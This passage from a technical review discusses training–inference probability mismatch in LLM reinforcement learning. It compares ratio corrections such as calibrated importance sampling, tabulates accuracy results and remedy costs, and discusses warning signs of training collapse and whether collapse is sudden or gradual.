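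Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show why a single cap treats tokens unevenly. If the training engine gives a token probability p, its ratio is

$$k = p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the difference between the engines' log-odds. Suppose that e^ε is 3. A token with p = 0.99 then has a ratio of 1.02, while one with p = 0.1 has a ratio of 2.8. A cap of 2 would change only the second, although the engines disagree equally about both in terms of log-odds. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion in *Taming the Tail*. Their bound on the mismatch vanishes for very likely tokens but stays large for unlikely ones.

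Yu and colleagues' method, calibrated importance sampling, caps the ratio at 1 + λ(1 − p), with a small adjustment when p is close to 1. With their default λ of 2.3, the cap is 3.07 for the unlikely token and about 1.02 for the likely one. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school mathematics, using three seeds, and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks:

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
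|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact token ratios | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Token ratios capped at 2 | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Tokens outside a fixed range discarded | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Answers with large ratios discarded | 31.2% | 36.1% | 68.7% |
| FP16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

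Calibrated importance sampling scored highest on all three models, though some margins are within the variation between seeds. The uncorrected models still finished more accurate than they started, so the table measures how well the models trained more than whether collapse was prevented. FP16 helped only a little here, which is unsurprising because higher precision doesn't guarantee that the engines select the same experts.

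A badly chosen ratio correction can ruin a model. When Yu and colleagues capped every ratio at 1.13, the first model's average accuracy fell to 8.9%. When they kept their own cap but also raised the smallest ratios, accuracy fell to 6.0%. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the ratio corrections they tried prolonged training but ended in a more complete collapse than training without correction.

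Each remedy has its own cost:

| Remedy | Main cost or limitation |
|---|---|
| Capped or masked token ratios | Some bias remains, and the GRPO versions add about 25% to training computation by Qi and colleagues' estimate |
| Whole-answer ratios | High variance slows learning, and masking discards entire answers |
| FP16 in both engines | Its narrower range requires rescaling the loss and could cause overflow in very large models |
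| 32-bit inference | Inference is nearly three times slower |
| Replaying expert choices | Training is about 3% slower and uses more memory, and the method applies only to mixture-of-experts models |
| Identical computation in both engines | A fixed order of operations sacrifices speed, and developers must adapt both engines |
| Lower learning rate | Learning is slower, and the schedule must suit the run |

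In the VeXact experiments, a combination of two corrections, capping token ratios and rejecting whole answers with a large total mismatch, came close to the zero-mismatch run. The researchers could judge the thresholds against that run, but developers normally don't have such a run.

### Warning signs

Directly comparing the two engines' probabilities gives the most specific warning of a collapse. Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch grew before the collapse in every algorithm that failed, while it stayed bounded in the stable ones. In the worst cases, one engine gave a token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0, even though both had the same parameters.

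The more common KL chart, which tracks how far an update moves the training engine's probabilities, does not always show the problem. In the VeXact experiments, it stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps of the GRPO run with recalculated probabilities, while the reward was already falling. The gradient norm spiked even later.

Zhang and colleagues recommend watching the average answer length, which roughly tripled around step 110 of their Qwen3-4B run, almost 200 steps before the collapse. They proved that the error in the gradient is at most proportional to T², where T is the answer length, so tripling the length raises this limit ninefold. The error itself may not grow that much, and *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* argues that such limits are too loose to be useful for long answers. It derives tighter limits proportional to T¹·⁵ and T.

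Their scheduler halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. They suggest an interval of about 1.8 times the step at which length surges. An interval of 204 steps worked for the 4-billion-parameter model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, length surged at about step 90 and an interval of 160 steps worked best. The factor of 1.8 is based on only these two models, which are from the same family.

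A surge in length can also be a false alarm, because answers lengthen during ordinary learning too. In Ma and colleagues' base-model experiment, answers lengthened faster early in the stable R3 run than in the runs without R3. Reacting to a false alarm may do little harm, since Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate early didn't significantly hurt performance.

### A threshold or a slow drift?

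Sudden collapses probably result from a slow drift that becomes visible late. In the failed runs that Qi and colleagues and Ma and colleagues tracked, the mismatch increased over many steps before the collapse, and no study identifies a fixed level at which a run always fails. Steady growth alone can make a collapse look sudden, as in the earlier example of backtracking, whose odds doubled every round.

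There could still be a point after which a run can't recover. Zhang and colleagues' scheduler prevented collapse when its interval was 204 steps but only delayed it when the interval was 250. This doesn't show where such a point is, because the longer interval delayed every cut, not just the first. A cleaner test would be to restart a failing run from several checkpoints from before the collapse, using an engine without mismatch, and see which restarts recover.

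Researchers could also run a collapsed checkpoint in the training engine. If it still solved problems there, part of the lost reward would come from the inference engine's version of the model. If it failed in both engines, the updates had damaged the model itself.
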